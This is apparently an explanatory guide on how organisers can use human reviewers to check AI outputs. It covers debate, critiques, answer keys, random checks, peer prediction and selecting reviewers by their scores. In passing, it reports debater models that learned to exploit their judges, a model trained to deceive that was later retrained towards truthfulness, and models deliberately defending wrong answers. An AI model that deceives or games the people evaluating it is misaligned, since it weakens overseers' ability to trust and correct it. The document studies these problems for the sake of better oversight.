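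About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Where one belief was more common, Carro and colleagues randomly discarded responses from the larger group to even out the numbers, rather than recruiting people for their false beliefs.

In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of the 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen judges switched to the true statement and four to the false one. Consultancy, tested on 80 other people, did not improve accuracy, although average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

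The gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit, because the 92 judges happened to start well below chance. In two other experiments, people also judged the same statement before and after a debate, with both judgments made before any group discussion. Across all three experiments, 324 judges went from 48% right to 59%, a gain of about ten points. In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

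Judges who began with a false general belief improved the most after the debate in the main experiment, but their accuracy rose only from 20% to 44%, which is still below chance.

An accuracy of 58% or 59% is too low for most practical uses. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and judges assess its answers correctly 59% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Out of 100 answers, they would flag about 43, containing 6 of the 10 errors, while 43 answers picked at random would contain about 4. Judges who were right 88% of the time, as in Khan's experiment, would flag about 20 answers, containing nearly 9 errors. Even these judges should refer the flagged answers to a specialist rather than overrule the model, because about 11 of the 20 would be correct.

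Accepting a model's answer would have been far more accurate here too. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when asked about the same statements without a debate. These figures depend on the researchers' own statements, which no subject specialist had checked.

Debate doesn't always improve judgments, even when it concerns a text the judges can't see. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates between models about who was guilty in a detective story. They knew the story only through the debaters, and picked the right one of two suspects about 52% of the time. The puzzles were meant to mislead, since the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story most often wrongly accused.

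In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one language model, so ordinary debates may mislead people less. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The more accurate group may simply have read more carefully, but asking reviewers to name the evidence that decided their verdicts takes little effort.

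Judges were also right more often when the honest debater spoke first (63% compared with 41%). There were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each, so the stories in which the honest debater went first may have been easier. An organiser can avoid the problem by having both sides write at the same time and randomising which one appears first.

The table compares the experiments that used human judges. The figures for Carro and colleagues combine the three groups that judged the same statement before and after a debate.

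| Experiment | What the debaters had that judges lacked | Without a debate | After a debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | More time with the text | 75% | 72% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The whole text | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | The whole text | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 63% | 70% | 60% |
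| Carro and colleagues | A model's general knowledge | 48% | 59% | 49% |
| Liu and colleagues | The whole story | Not measured | About 52% | Not tested |

### Votes, discussion and confidence

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the experiments, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

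Both methods gained 14 groups, and weighting put only two more groups right at the end than a simple majority did. Because the weights came from how confident people said they were, the result doesn't show what would happen if an organiser gave more weight to people with better track records, which might work better.

Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. In one experiment, small groups talked about the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance. An organiser who already has independent verdicts therefore has little reason to pay for discussion as well.

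Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Among people who had read a debate, verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts, but they made up only 28% of the total. In Khan's experiment, the researchers kept about two-thirds of the questions when they ignored verdicts with less than 75% confidence, and judges were right on 94% of those. The judges' higher accuracy may be partly due to their long practice, and to quotations that gave them good reason to be sure.

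### Critiques

A critique is simpler than a debate. A model reads an answer and reports what is wrong with it, and the reviewer decides whether the objection is sound. The critic doesn't have to defend another answer, so a critique also works when there is only one answer.

William Saunders and colleagues tested critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and Nat McAleese and colleagues tested critiques of code by OpenAI's CriticGPT in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises this early work as showing that critiques help people find flaws, but that critics also report problems that don't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but gave answers that were harder to criticise.

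A person is needed in the process to filter out false objections. Suppose a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. A critic finds the real error in 7 of the wrong answers and invents an error in 18 of the right ones. Someone who believes every critique will flag 25 answers, of which 7 are wrong. If a reviewer checks each objection and dismisses 12 of the 18 false ones and 1 of the 7 real ones, 12 flagged answers remain, and 6 of them are wrong. The specialist then has about half as many answers to check, but one more error is missed. The review helps only if the reviewer can tell real objections from false ones.

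Some objections are much easier to check than others. A reviewer can check "Clause 8.4 waives the fee after a serious breach" by reading the clause, and "the program fails when the list is empty" by having someone run the program on an empty list. "This dose is too high for a patient with poor kidney function" is just as specific, but a nonexpert can check it only with a reliable dosing table. An organiser should therefore require critics to attach a quotation or a test to each objection.

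### When a critique helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. All their judges were language models, so the results only suggest how critiques would help human judges. A stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it. A copy of that model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its own solution without a critic.

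The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions, rose by 7 to 16 points in those three and did not change significantly in the other two. The share of wrong solutions that the judges caught rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their false-alarm rate stayed about the same. A second round of argument added nothing, and the judges reached the same verdict after a single critique as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

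In the three successful pairings, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did alone, and the judge worked through the problem instead of repeating the critic's opinion. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less when they had a critique. In the correct verdicts that transcript reviewers examined, one of these judges did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to prove a rule, but people may well become less careful too when given a critique.

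In the successful pairings, the judges were about as accurate as the critic, so an organisation could have got much the same verdicts from the critic without paying for a judge. Human reviewers are worth adding only if they reject enough of the critic's false objections to be more accurate than the critic.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results from full debates when they replaced the human judges with language models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. These models could often answer correctly without a debate, so a debate could more easily lead them to a wrong answer. Adding judges didn't reliably help, and forcing panels of identical models to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

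Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, because a much weaker judge can't follow the argument and an equally capable one learns little from it. Their human judges probably knew far less than the debaters and still improved, which doesn't fit this idea well. Debates may also become less reliable if developers train models on them, since some trained debaters have learned to exploit their judges.

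### Choosing between a debate, a critique and no help

If reviewers have time to read everything they need, they should start without help. Parrish's judges could read the text for up to five minutes, and they gained nothing from arguments. Arguments also take time to read, and the debates about COVID-19 took about 11 minutes each. Relevant extracts are the first help to add, because they save searching without pushing the reviewer towards an answer.

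A single critique is a better choice than a debate when there is one AI answer to check and the reviewer can test an objection against a document or by running a program. It suits tasks such as finding exceptions missing from a contract summary or unusual inputs that make code fail. The organiser should first measure how often the critic is right on items with known answers, because a critic that is no more accurate than the reviewers will mostly waste their time.

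A full debate is worth its extra length when there are two definite answers, the evidence is somewhere in a text too long to read, and software can verify the quotations. It also makes sense when the organiser suspects a model may be deliberately defending a wrong answer, since an honest opponent has a reason to expose it. The organiser should avoid giving reviewers a single model that argues for an assigned answer, because that raised confidence without improving accuracy.

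If a reviewer would need professional training to judge an objection, neither a debate nor a critique can replace a specialist. A critique may still help the specialist decide where to look.

The experiments leave enough doubt that an organiser should test on its own work whether to give reviewers a critique, a debate or no help. It should compare reviewers' accuracy and speed under each option on the same known-answer items, and also score the critic's verdicts without any reviewer. If the critic alone does as well as the reviewers who read its critiques, those reviewers are not improving on its verdicts.

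## Building the questions that give reviewers a track record

An organiser can score reviewers only on AI outputs it already knows to be right or wrong. Finding that out usually takes some of the specialist time the organiser hoped to save, and a mistake in the answer key distorts every reviewer's score.

### Where the answers come from

The most trustworthy answers are outcomes, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the AI output. A biopsy shows whether a mole was melanoma, a program passes or fails its tests, and a court rules on whether a clause is enforceable. The organiser can give the model only the facts that people had before the outcome, then compare its answer with what happened. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes research on patients whom an emergency department had already treated. In one case,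 an OpenAI model correctly suspected that a history of lupus explained the patient's illness.

Outcomes can still mislead. Doctors biopsy moles that look suspicious, so a test built from biopsies will contain few ordinary moles. A program can pass its tests and still have a bug, and a higher court can overturn a ruling. Good advice can also have a bad outcome. Telling a patient with a mild headache to wait a week may be right even if the patient turns out to have a tumour.

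Where there is no outcome, the next best source is agreement among several specialists who judge separately. Suppose two specialists each judge 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 68% of the questions, and 94% of their shared answers will be right. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if both learned the same outdated rule. A single specialist is the cheapest source but the least trustworthy, since nothing reveals that person's mistakes.

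*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) shows how often specialists can disagree with an official answer. The researchers gave clinicians 319 questions from medical exams, most of them chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong. Two clinicians answered each question. They could see GPT-4's answer and use the internet, and they typically spent about half an hour on each question. Individual clinicians matched the official answer on only 51% to 59% of their questions. On 97 questions, neither clinician matched it. The researchers set these aside because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the official answer was wrong, or British and American doctors follow different rules.

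Mistakes in the answer key make good and bad reviewers look more alike. Suppose one reviewer judges 90% of outputs correctly and another 60%. If the key is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, they will score 74% and 56%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, so it is easier to miss by chance. A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the specialist will gain points for them.

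### When the model is right more often than the specialists

Specialists' verdicts stop being a safe standard once a model is better than they are at the task. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that October, in which an AI system and physicians worked through simulated cases by asking for information and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 80% on more typical emergency cases and the physicians 47%.

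If one of these physicians had written the answer key for the hard cases, and the physician's mistakes were unrelated to the system's, 64% of the system's correct diagnoses would have counted as wrong. A reviewer who rightly accepted those diagnoses would have looked incompetent.

The study didn't include teams of specialists, who would probably have done better than individual physicians. Even so, an organiser testing reviewers on hard diagnoses should base the correct answers on what doctors eventually found, not on one doctor's opinion of the AI output. Specialists can write good questions about narrower matters, such as whether a dose exceeds the limit in a guideline.

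They can also start from the known outcome and work back to where the model went wrong, which is probably easier than solving the case. An experiment with AI models supports this. In an updated version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the first error in flawed solutions to hard science questions. The best model agreed with the specialists about the error 69% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 agreed 79% of the time when it could also see the correct solution.

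### Making the test resemble the work

The organiser should run the current model on past cases with known outcomes, and use its wrong answers along with some of the right ones. The easiest way to get wrong answers is to plant errors in right ones, for example by changing a notice period from 30 days to 60, but a reviewer who finds many planted errors may only be good at spotting altered numbers. When a model makes its own mistake, the rest of its answer usually fits the mistake, so nothing looks out of place.

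Specialists' corrections of live work are another source of real errors, though they include only errors the specialists noticed. Planted errors are still useful for testing reviewers on dangerous mistakes that the model has made only once or twice. For instance, a specialist could delete the question about pregnancy from a model's advice on a drug to test whether reviewers notice omissions.

The items should also be about as hard as live work, and the simplest way to ensure this is to draw them at random from that work. It is common instead to choose questions that the model got wrong, which makes the test too hard, or to keep only items on which specialists agree, which probably makes it too easy. In *FindTheFlaws*, for example, two medical reviewers checked AI-written arguments about surgery sentence by sentence, and for 20% of the sentences only one of them saw a problem. The researchers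 left these sentences out of their tests, which made the answer key more reliable. An organiser that does the same will have no track record for its reviewers on disputed outputs, so it should send any that it recognises to a specialist.

Reviewers must not be able to tell which items are tests, or they will save their effort for those. Test items need the same layout, length and deadline as the other items. Old cases need particular care, because a reviewer may recognize them by an out-of-date price or a drug that doctors no longer prescribe.

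Even well-hidden items leak, because reviewers remember them, discuss them or find the original case online. Feedback also uses up items. Once the organiser tells reviewers the answer, it can't test them on that item again. The organiser can detect leaks by comparing scores on old and new items of the same type. If reviewers get 95% of the old items right and 80% of the new ones, the organiser should retire the old ones. It needs a steady supply of replacements so that it always has enough items to rank reviewers. It may need more to decide how much weight to give each reviewer's vote.

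### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Half the items on a test may contain errors, because a test with few errors can't measure how often a reviewer catches them. In live work with a good model, only 2% of outputs may contain errors. People who rarely see errors come to expect none and want stronger evidence before they object, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It is a familiar worry in airport security, where screeners rarely find a weapon.

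Suppose a reviewer practises on a test in which half the outputs are wrong, then checks 1,000 live outputs, 20 of which are wrong. The table compares what would happen if the reviewer kept the same habits with what might happen after a few weeks of seeing hardly any errors.

| | Same habits as on the test | After getting used to rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
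| Errors found, out of 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Correct outputs flagged, out of 980 | 196 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 94% |

The reviewer is about equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones in both columns, and has only become less willing to flag anything. An organiser who looked only at accuracy would think the reviewer had improved, even though missed errors had risen from 4 to 10.

*FindTheFlaws* hints that expectations alone can change a specialist's verdicts. The clinicians worked on the first 149 medical questions without being told how often GPT-4 was wrong. Before the remaining 170, the researchers told them it had got only 20% of the set right. One clinician, who worked on all the questions, then agreed with GPT-4 less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians as a group didn't change. The later questions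 may also have been clearer, so this is weak evidence.

The best protection is to mix test items into live work, so that the organiser measures reviewers' catch rate on an ordinary day. A separate entrance exam will tend to overstate that rate, because reviewers taking it are alert and expect errors. Mixing in wrong outputs also makes errors more common. If the organiser adds 80 wrong outputs and 20 right ones to the 1,000 in the example, the share of errors rises from 2% to 9%, and reviewers have 10% more outputs to check.

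### A ready-made source of items

An organiser without its own questions could start with *FindTheFlaws*, a set of five datasets of correct and incorrect solutions. Specialists marked or described many of the errors.

| Dataset | What it contains | Where the errors come from |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions, 222 of which the researchers considered reliable | GPT-4's own mistakes |
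| GPQA Diamond Plus | A right and a wrong solution to each of 191 hard science questions | GPT-4 drafted them, and specialists made most of them subtler |
| Modified TheoremQA | A right and a wrong solution to each of 95 questions, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 planted them, and the researchers checked them |
| Python650 | Programs for 648 problems, about half of them faulty, with arguments for and against each program | GPT-4 planted bugs, and tests confirmed them |
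| CELS | 452 AI-written arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, marked sentence by sentence | Mistakes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made while arguing for both right and wrong answers |

The medical answers are the closest to real reviewing, because GPT-4 wasn't told to make errors. However, all five datasets rely on old models, and newer models may make different mistakes. A reviewer could also look up the answers, which are public, or copy a newer model's verdict. The datasets are therefore better for training reviewers and showing specialists how to mark errors than for deciding whom to hire.

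*FindTheFlaws* also tested whether people could say what was wrong with a solution, not only that it was wrong. The table gives the results for specialists who served as a standard of comparison.

| What specialists judged | Flagged flawed material as wrong | Identified the actual flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's medical answers | 44% | 34% |
| Explanations of whether a program works | 92% | 60% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 82% | 59% |
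| Sentences in arguments about surgery | 90% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |

Programmers flagged nearly all the misleading explanations of code, but in about a third of those cases they didn't name the flaw listed in the answer key. The scoring may account for some of these misses. Some programmers may have found a different, genuine problem, and the language model that judged whether two descriptions of an error matched may have made mistakes.

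Naming the flaw is still a stricter test than flagging the output, because guessing helps much less. Suppose a reviewer finds the real error in 40% of wrong outputs and tosses a coin on the rest. They will flag 70% of the wrong outputs. If they must instead pick the faulty sentence from ten, guessing at random on the rest, they will score 46%, much closer to the 40% they really find. Pointing to the supposed error also saves time for the specialist who reads the flagged output.

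The hardest cases in *FindTheFlaws* were explanations that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Specialists identified the problem in only 26% of them. An organiser should therefore decide in advance whether reviewers are expected to flag right answers with bad reasoning and, if they are, include some among the questions.

### Checking only a random sample

An organiser with few known answers can collect reviewers' verdicts first and then have a specialist check some of them. A 2019 experiment tried this with historical claims. The specialist was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in nonfiction books.

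1. Van Nostrand chose ten claims from a history of European industrialisation, such as that Britain's laws before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than those on the Continent. She spent three minutes on each, giving a rough estimate of how accurate it was.
2. Forecasters predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, and explained their reasoning. Besides a basic fee, they earned money for improving on the group's combined forecast.
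3. The organisers picked eight of the ten claims at random, and Van Nostrand researched them for six hours. She could see facts and sources that the forecasters had found, but not their predictions or opinions.
4. The organisers scored the forecasts against her conclusions.

One group consisted of 19 people who had joined a mailing list for forecasting experiments. Their combined forecasts scored −0.5 on a logarithmic scale, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happened. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5% chance. A second group, of ordinary online crowdworkers, did no better than her quick estimates. Neither group had been selected by track record, and the crowdworkers had spent less effort and didn't know whose conclusions they were predicting.

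The first group's forecasts cost 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, and the organisers estimated that money spent on the forecasters bought 73% as much information as money spent on her. But most of the benefit came from the first two forecasts on each question, so a smaller group might have been worth the cost.

Random checking gives reviewers a reason to be careful because they don't know which of their answers will count. Suppose a reviewer values the extra effort of checking an output carefully at £1, and that effort raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 80%. If a specialist checks every output, the bonus for a correct verdict must be more than £3.33 to make the effort worthwhile, since 0.3 × £3.33 is £1. If the specialist checks one output in ten, the bonus must be ten times as large, or £33.33. The organiser pays it a tenth as often, so the expected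 cost of bonuses is the same and the specialist does 90% less work.

This reasoning assumes that reviewers trust the organiser to choose at random and don't mind irregular pay. The 2019 experiment was a weak test of it, because Van Nostrand checked eight of every ten claims. The experiment also rewarded people for predicting one researcher's conclusions. If that researcher has a blind spot, forecasters do best by copying it. The forecasters' comments may also have influenced her conclusions, which would have made their predictions look more accurate.

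Random checks still have a great advantage over prepared items. The organiser chooses which outputs to check after the reviewers have finished, so there is no test to recognise or leak, and the checked outputs are as difficult as the rest. But random checks find few errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, 100 random checks will find about two errors, far too few to measure anyone's catch rate, so an organiser will usually also need prepared items that contain errors.

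### Scoring reviewers against one another

Peer prediction needs no known answers. It scores people by how well their answers help to predict other people's answers. Others developed it for people, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) later used it to evaluate and train language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

In their version, a third party estimates how likely Ben is to give each possible answer, then sees Anna's answer and estimates again. Anna's score is log *Q* − log *P*, where *P* is the first probability given to Ben's actual answer and *Q* is the second. Suppose Ben flags 20% of outputs in general, but 60% of those that Anna flags. When Anna flags an output, she scores log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10 using natural logarithms, if Ben flags it too, and log(0.4/0.8), or about −0.69, if he accepts it. On average she gains from flagging. A reviewer who flags outputs at random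 scores zero, because their flags don't change the prediction.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, honest answers are the best response to other people's honest answers. The method also worked well in their experiments with models, where they used scores from a small model to train one about sixty times larger that had learned to deceive. The larger model recovered most of its lost truthfulness. These results don't show how well the method would work with paid human reviewers, who can talk to one another and may want to avoid effort.

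Peer prediction fails when reviewers make the same mistake. Suppose Anna is the only reviewer who notices that a contract summary leaves out an important exception. She flags the summary, everyone else accepts it, and she loses 0.69 points for each colleague who missed the error. If the others always accept fluent summaries and flag clumsy ones, they will earn high scores because their verdicts predict one another well, however often they are wrong.

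Asking people to predict others' answers can sometimes identify a lone expert when most people are wrong. In a talk about their paper, Qiu and colleagues used a puzzle about a circle of radius 1 that rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people think the small circle turns three times, but it turns four times because going around the large circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that others will answer three, while people who answer three are unlikely to predict an answer of four, so a rule that favours the better predictor would pick out the expert. The rule couldn't find the right answer if everyone answered three. That could happen, since even the person who set this question for the American SAT exam in 1982 got it wrong.

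The mathematical guarantee assumes that people have the same general expectations about how everyone's answers are related. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they show that a large and varied group can partly replace it. This gives organisers a reason to recruit reviewers with different backgrounds, though variety won't help them catch an omission that only a lawyer would notice.

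Reviewers can also score well by agreeing on a shortcut, such as flagging every answer longer than a page. Occasional checks by a specialist make this riskier, but an organiser that can afford them may not need peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared peer prediction backed by random checks with a simpler scheme that pays reviewers according to the specialist's verdict when there is a check and a fixed amount otherwise. It concluded that adding peer prediction makes things worse. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to spotting reviewers who answer carelessly or at random than to finding the most accurate ones.

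## Recruiting and selecting reviewers by score

An organiser can choose reviewers by scoring candidates on items with known answers. In a large group, the best scores are usually partly due to lucky guesses, so the organiser has to work out how much of each score reflects skill. It should also check that candidates differ in skill, since selection can't improve a crowd whose members are equally accurate.

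### From open recruitment to a tested crowd

A sensible procedure gives many people a cheap test and spends more on testing those who do well.

1. Recruit widely. The organiser pays anyone who can read the material comfortably to take a short test, whatever their qualifications or work history.
2. Screen out people who are guessing. Each candidate judges about 20 items, and the pass mark is low enough to keep nearly everyone who is good.
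3. Put those who pass on probation. For several weeks they do ordinary work with 100 to 200 new known-answer items mixed in, and the organiser doesn't yet rely on their verdicts.
4. Keep measuring. Reviewers who stay get a few new known-answer items every week, and the organiser adds the results to their track records.

About half the known-answer outputs should be wrong, so that a candidate who accepts everything scores only 50%. The organiser should also look at the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs a candidate identifies, but interpret it cautiously, because on a test with 25 wrong outputs, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 60% could easily score 50% or 70%.

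The organiser also has to make sure that the person who passed the test does the work, because that person's track record is no evidence of a substitute's accuracy. Recchia and colleagues allowed the freelancers in their second experiment to send a substitute, and at least one did.

### How luck gets people through a test

Suppose 1,000 candidates each judge 20 items, and all of them have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning they would get 70% right on a very long test. About 35 will still get 18 or more right. If the organiser hires these 35, their scores will fall from at least 90% on the test to about 70% on new work. Statisticians call this fall regression to the mean, and it happens whenever an organiser picks people for extreme scores that are partly luck.

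A real pool contains better and worse candidates. Suppose 950 people have a true accuracy of 70% and 50 have a true accuracy of 90%. On a 20-question test, about 34 people from each group will get 18 or more right. Selecting those people raises the share of 90% reviewers from one in twenty to about one in two, but the organiser still can't tell which of them are the 90% reviewers.

If these 68 people take a second test with 20 new items and the same pass mark, about 23 of the 90% reviewers will pass again, but only one of the others will. The retest adds about 1,350 judgments to the 20,000 the organiser has already paid for. However, more than half of the 50 best candidates will have failed one of the two tests. A pass mark of 16 on the first test would have kept 48 of them, along with about 226 weaker candidates whom the organiser would have to remove during probation.

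Reviewers who are closer in skill take many more items to tell apart. To hire people who are 80% accurate and turn away people who are 70% accurate, with a 5% risk of a mistake in each case, the organiser needs about 200 items and a pass mark of 151.

The organiser can roughly halve the average number of items by stopping as soon as the result is clear. The organiser starts with even odds that a candidate is an 80% reviewer rather than a 70% one. Each right answer multiplies the odds by 8/7, because an 80% reviewer is that much more likely to give it, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 2/3. The organiser hires the candidate when the odds reach 19 to 1 and rejects the candidate when they fall to 1 to 19. This takes about 100 items on average, though some candidates will need far more.

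### Estimating skill from a score

An organiser can correct scores for luck by moving each one towards the group average:

estimated skill = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. It is 0 if luck explains all the variation and 1 if luck explains none of it. Let *s* be the skill spread, measured as the standard deviation of people's true accuracy, *m* the group average and *n* the number of items. Then, roughly,

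reliability = *s*² / (*s*² + *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*).

The table applies this to a candidate who scores 90% in a group that averages 75%.

| Items in the test | Reliability, skill spread of 5 points | Estimated skill | Reliability, skill spread of 10 points | Estimated skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 | 78% | 0.52 | 83% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 81% | 0.73 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 84% | 0.84 | 88% |
| 200 | 0.73 | 86% | 0.91 | 89% |

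If candidates differ little in skill, we should expect someone who scores 90% on 20 items to perform only three percentage points above average, compared with eleven points for someone who gets the same score on 200 items.

The formula can also help an organiser divide its budget between recruiting and testing. Suppose the average candidate is 75% accurate, the skill spread is 5 points and true accuracy follows a bell curve. If the organiser tests 100 people on 50 items each and hires the top ten, those ten will average about 80.5% accuracy. Testing the same 100 people on 200 items each raises this to about 82.5% but takes 20,000 judgments instead of 5,000. Testing 1,000 people on 50 items each raises it to about 83.5% but takes 50,000 judgments. Testing in stages is cheaper because the organiser gives long tests only to people who might be worth hiring.

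Scores are comparable only if the items are equally hard. When candidates see different items, the organiser can compare each candidate's results with other people's results on the same items. A reviewer who gets 75% right on items where others average 60% is probably better than one who gets 85% right on items where others average 85%.

An organisation can also lose good reviewers to bad luck after it has hired them. Suppose it tests reviewers on 20 items each month and dismisses anyone who gets 12 or fewer right. A reviewer with a true accuracy of 80% has about a 3% chance of failing in any month, so the organisation would dismiss about a third of such reviewers within a year. It should judge people on their whole recent record and use one bad month only as a reason to test them more.

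### Checking that there is skill to select

An organiser can check whether reviewers differ in skill by splitting each person's items into two halves at random and scoring the halves separately. If people who do well on one half do no better than others on the other half, the test has detected no difference in skill to select on. If the two sets of scores correlate at *r*, the reliability of the whole test is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.67.

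A rougher check needs only the standard deviation of the scores. Recchia and colleagues published enough figures for this from their 48-question experiment, which compared freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers with ten people who didn't, but they didn't do the calculation themselves. If everyone had a true accuracy of 73%, luck would produce a standard deviation of at most about 6.4 percentage points on 48 questions. It would produce less if some questions were easy for everyone and others hard for everyone.

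Among people who saw GPT-4's answers, scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, or 6 points if they also got its research suggestions. These groups therefore show no clear sign of a spread in skill. This makes sense if most people followed the model, since anyone who always accepted its answers would score exactly 75%. An organiser that tested candidates this way and hired the top scorers would mostly be rewarding luck. It should instead test them without showing the model's verdict, at least at the start, even if they will see it in their later work.

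The scores of the ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers had a standard deviation of 12 points, or a variance of 144. Subtracting the variance due to luck, 6.4², leaves about 103 due to skill, so reliability is about 0.72. The best of the ten scored 89.6%, which shrinks to an estimated skill of 73 + 0.72 × (89.6 − 73), or about 85%. The next best scored 87.5%, which shrinks to about 83%. Both estimates are well above GPT-4's accuracy of 75%, and both people scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen its answers. The two lowest scorers got 50% and 58%.

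This result is promising for selection, but ten people are far too few to measure a skill spread well. In a larger group, the standard deviation could plausibly have been as low as 8 points, which would reduce the estimate for the top scorer to about 80%. Nobody tested these people again on new questions, so some of the spread could reflect temporary differences in effort. The researchers tried to pass on the top two's methods by training GPT-4o on 72 records of how they had researched their answers, but it did no better than when simply asked the questions.

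### Approval ratings and screening tests

Crowdsourcing sites give workers an approval rating, the share of their past work that employers accepted. Many organisers use it to choose workers, but it is poor evidence of accuracy because an employer paying for a judgment usually doesn't know the right answer. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues accepted only workers with a rating of at least 97%, yet the workers' unaided answers were barely better than chance.

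In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested how many highly rated workers could do a harder job, judging software-written summaries of articles. They recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk who had a rating of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. Workers studied examples, then judged three summaries on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article. The last article came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick particular answers.

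Sixty-two of the 200 workers failed the attention check. Only 26 matched the researchers' judgments closely enough to go on to a longer task of about an hour, and 12 finished it. The researchers paid about $43 in wages and fees for each worker they found. They hadn't rejected anyone's work, so even people who ignored the instructions kept their high approval ratings.

This screening made workers much more consistent. Zhang and colleagues next asked workers to rate how much information summaries shared with a reference summary. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.534 among the eight screened workers who finished, compared with 0.080 among 276 people who met the same platform requirements but hadn't taken the tests.

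There was no sign that the screened workers' ratings were also correct. On a sample of 50 questions, their combined ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4's. The 95% confidence interval for the workers ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so their ratings may have matched the experts' fairly well or tended strongly in the opposite direction. The experts also disagreed with one another quite often, which makes their ratings an uncertain standard.

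The design of the screening may explain part of this. The opening test compared workers' answers with the researchers' on only three summaries, and workers passed the hour-long stage just by finishing it. One worker got through even though most of their submissions took less time than an average person would need to read the article. An organiser should score accuracy on known-answer items throughout probation, and use completion and speed only to find people who aren't trying.

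Screening workers before the job was better than filtering them afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues let everyone do the work and then used a statistical method to discard unreliable workers, they kept 19% of the workers, who reached an agreement of only 0.380. Eight workers already vetted by CloudResearch, a recruitment company, reached 0.513. Hiring vetted workers is therefore a reasonable way to start, but these eight matched the experts no better than the other screened workers did.

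### Whether good judges stay good

Forecasting provides better evidence on whether high scores last, because each forecast can eventually be checked against what happened. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 people in the Good Judgment Project who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. They found forecasting skill to be "surprisingly consistent over time". All entrants had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of tests, so they were more capable and committed than an open online crowd.

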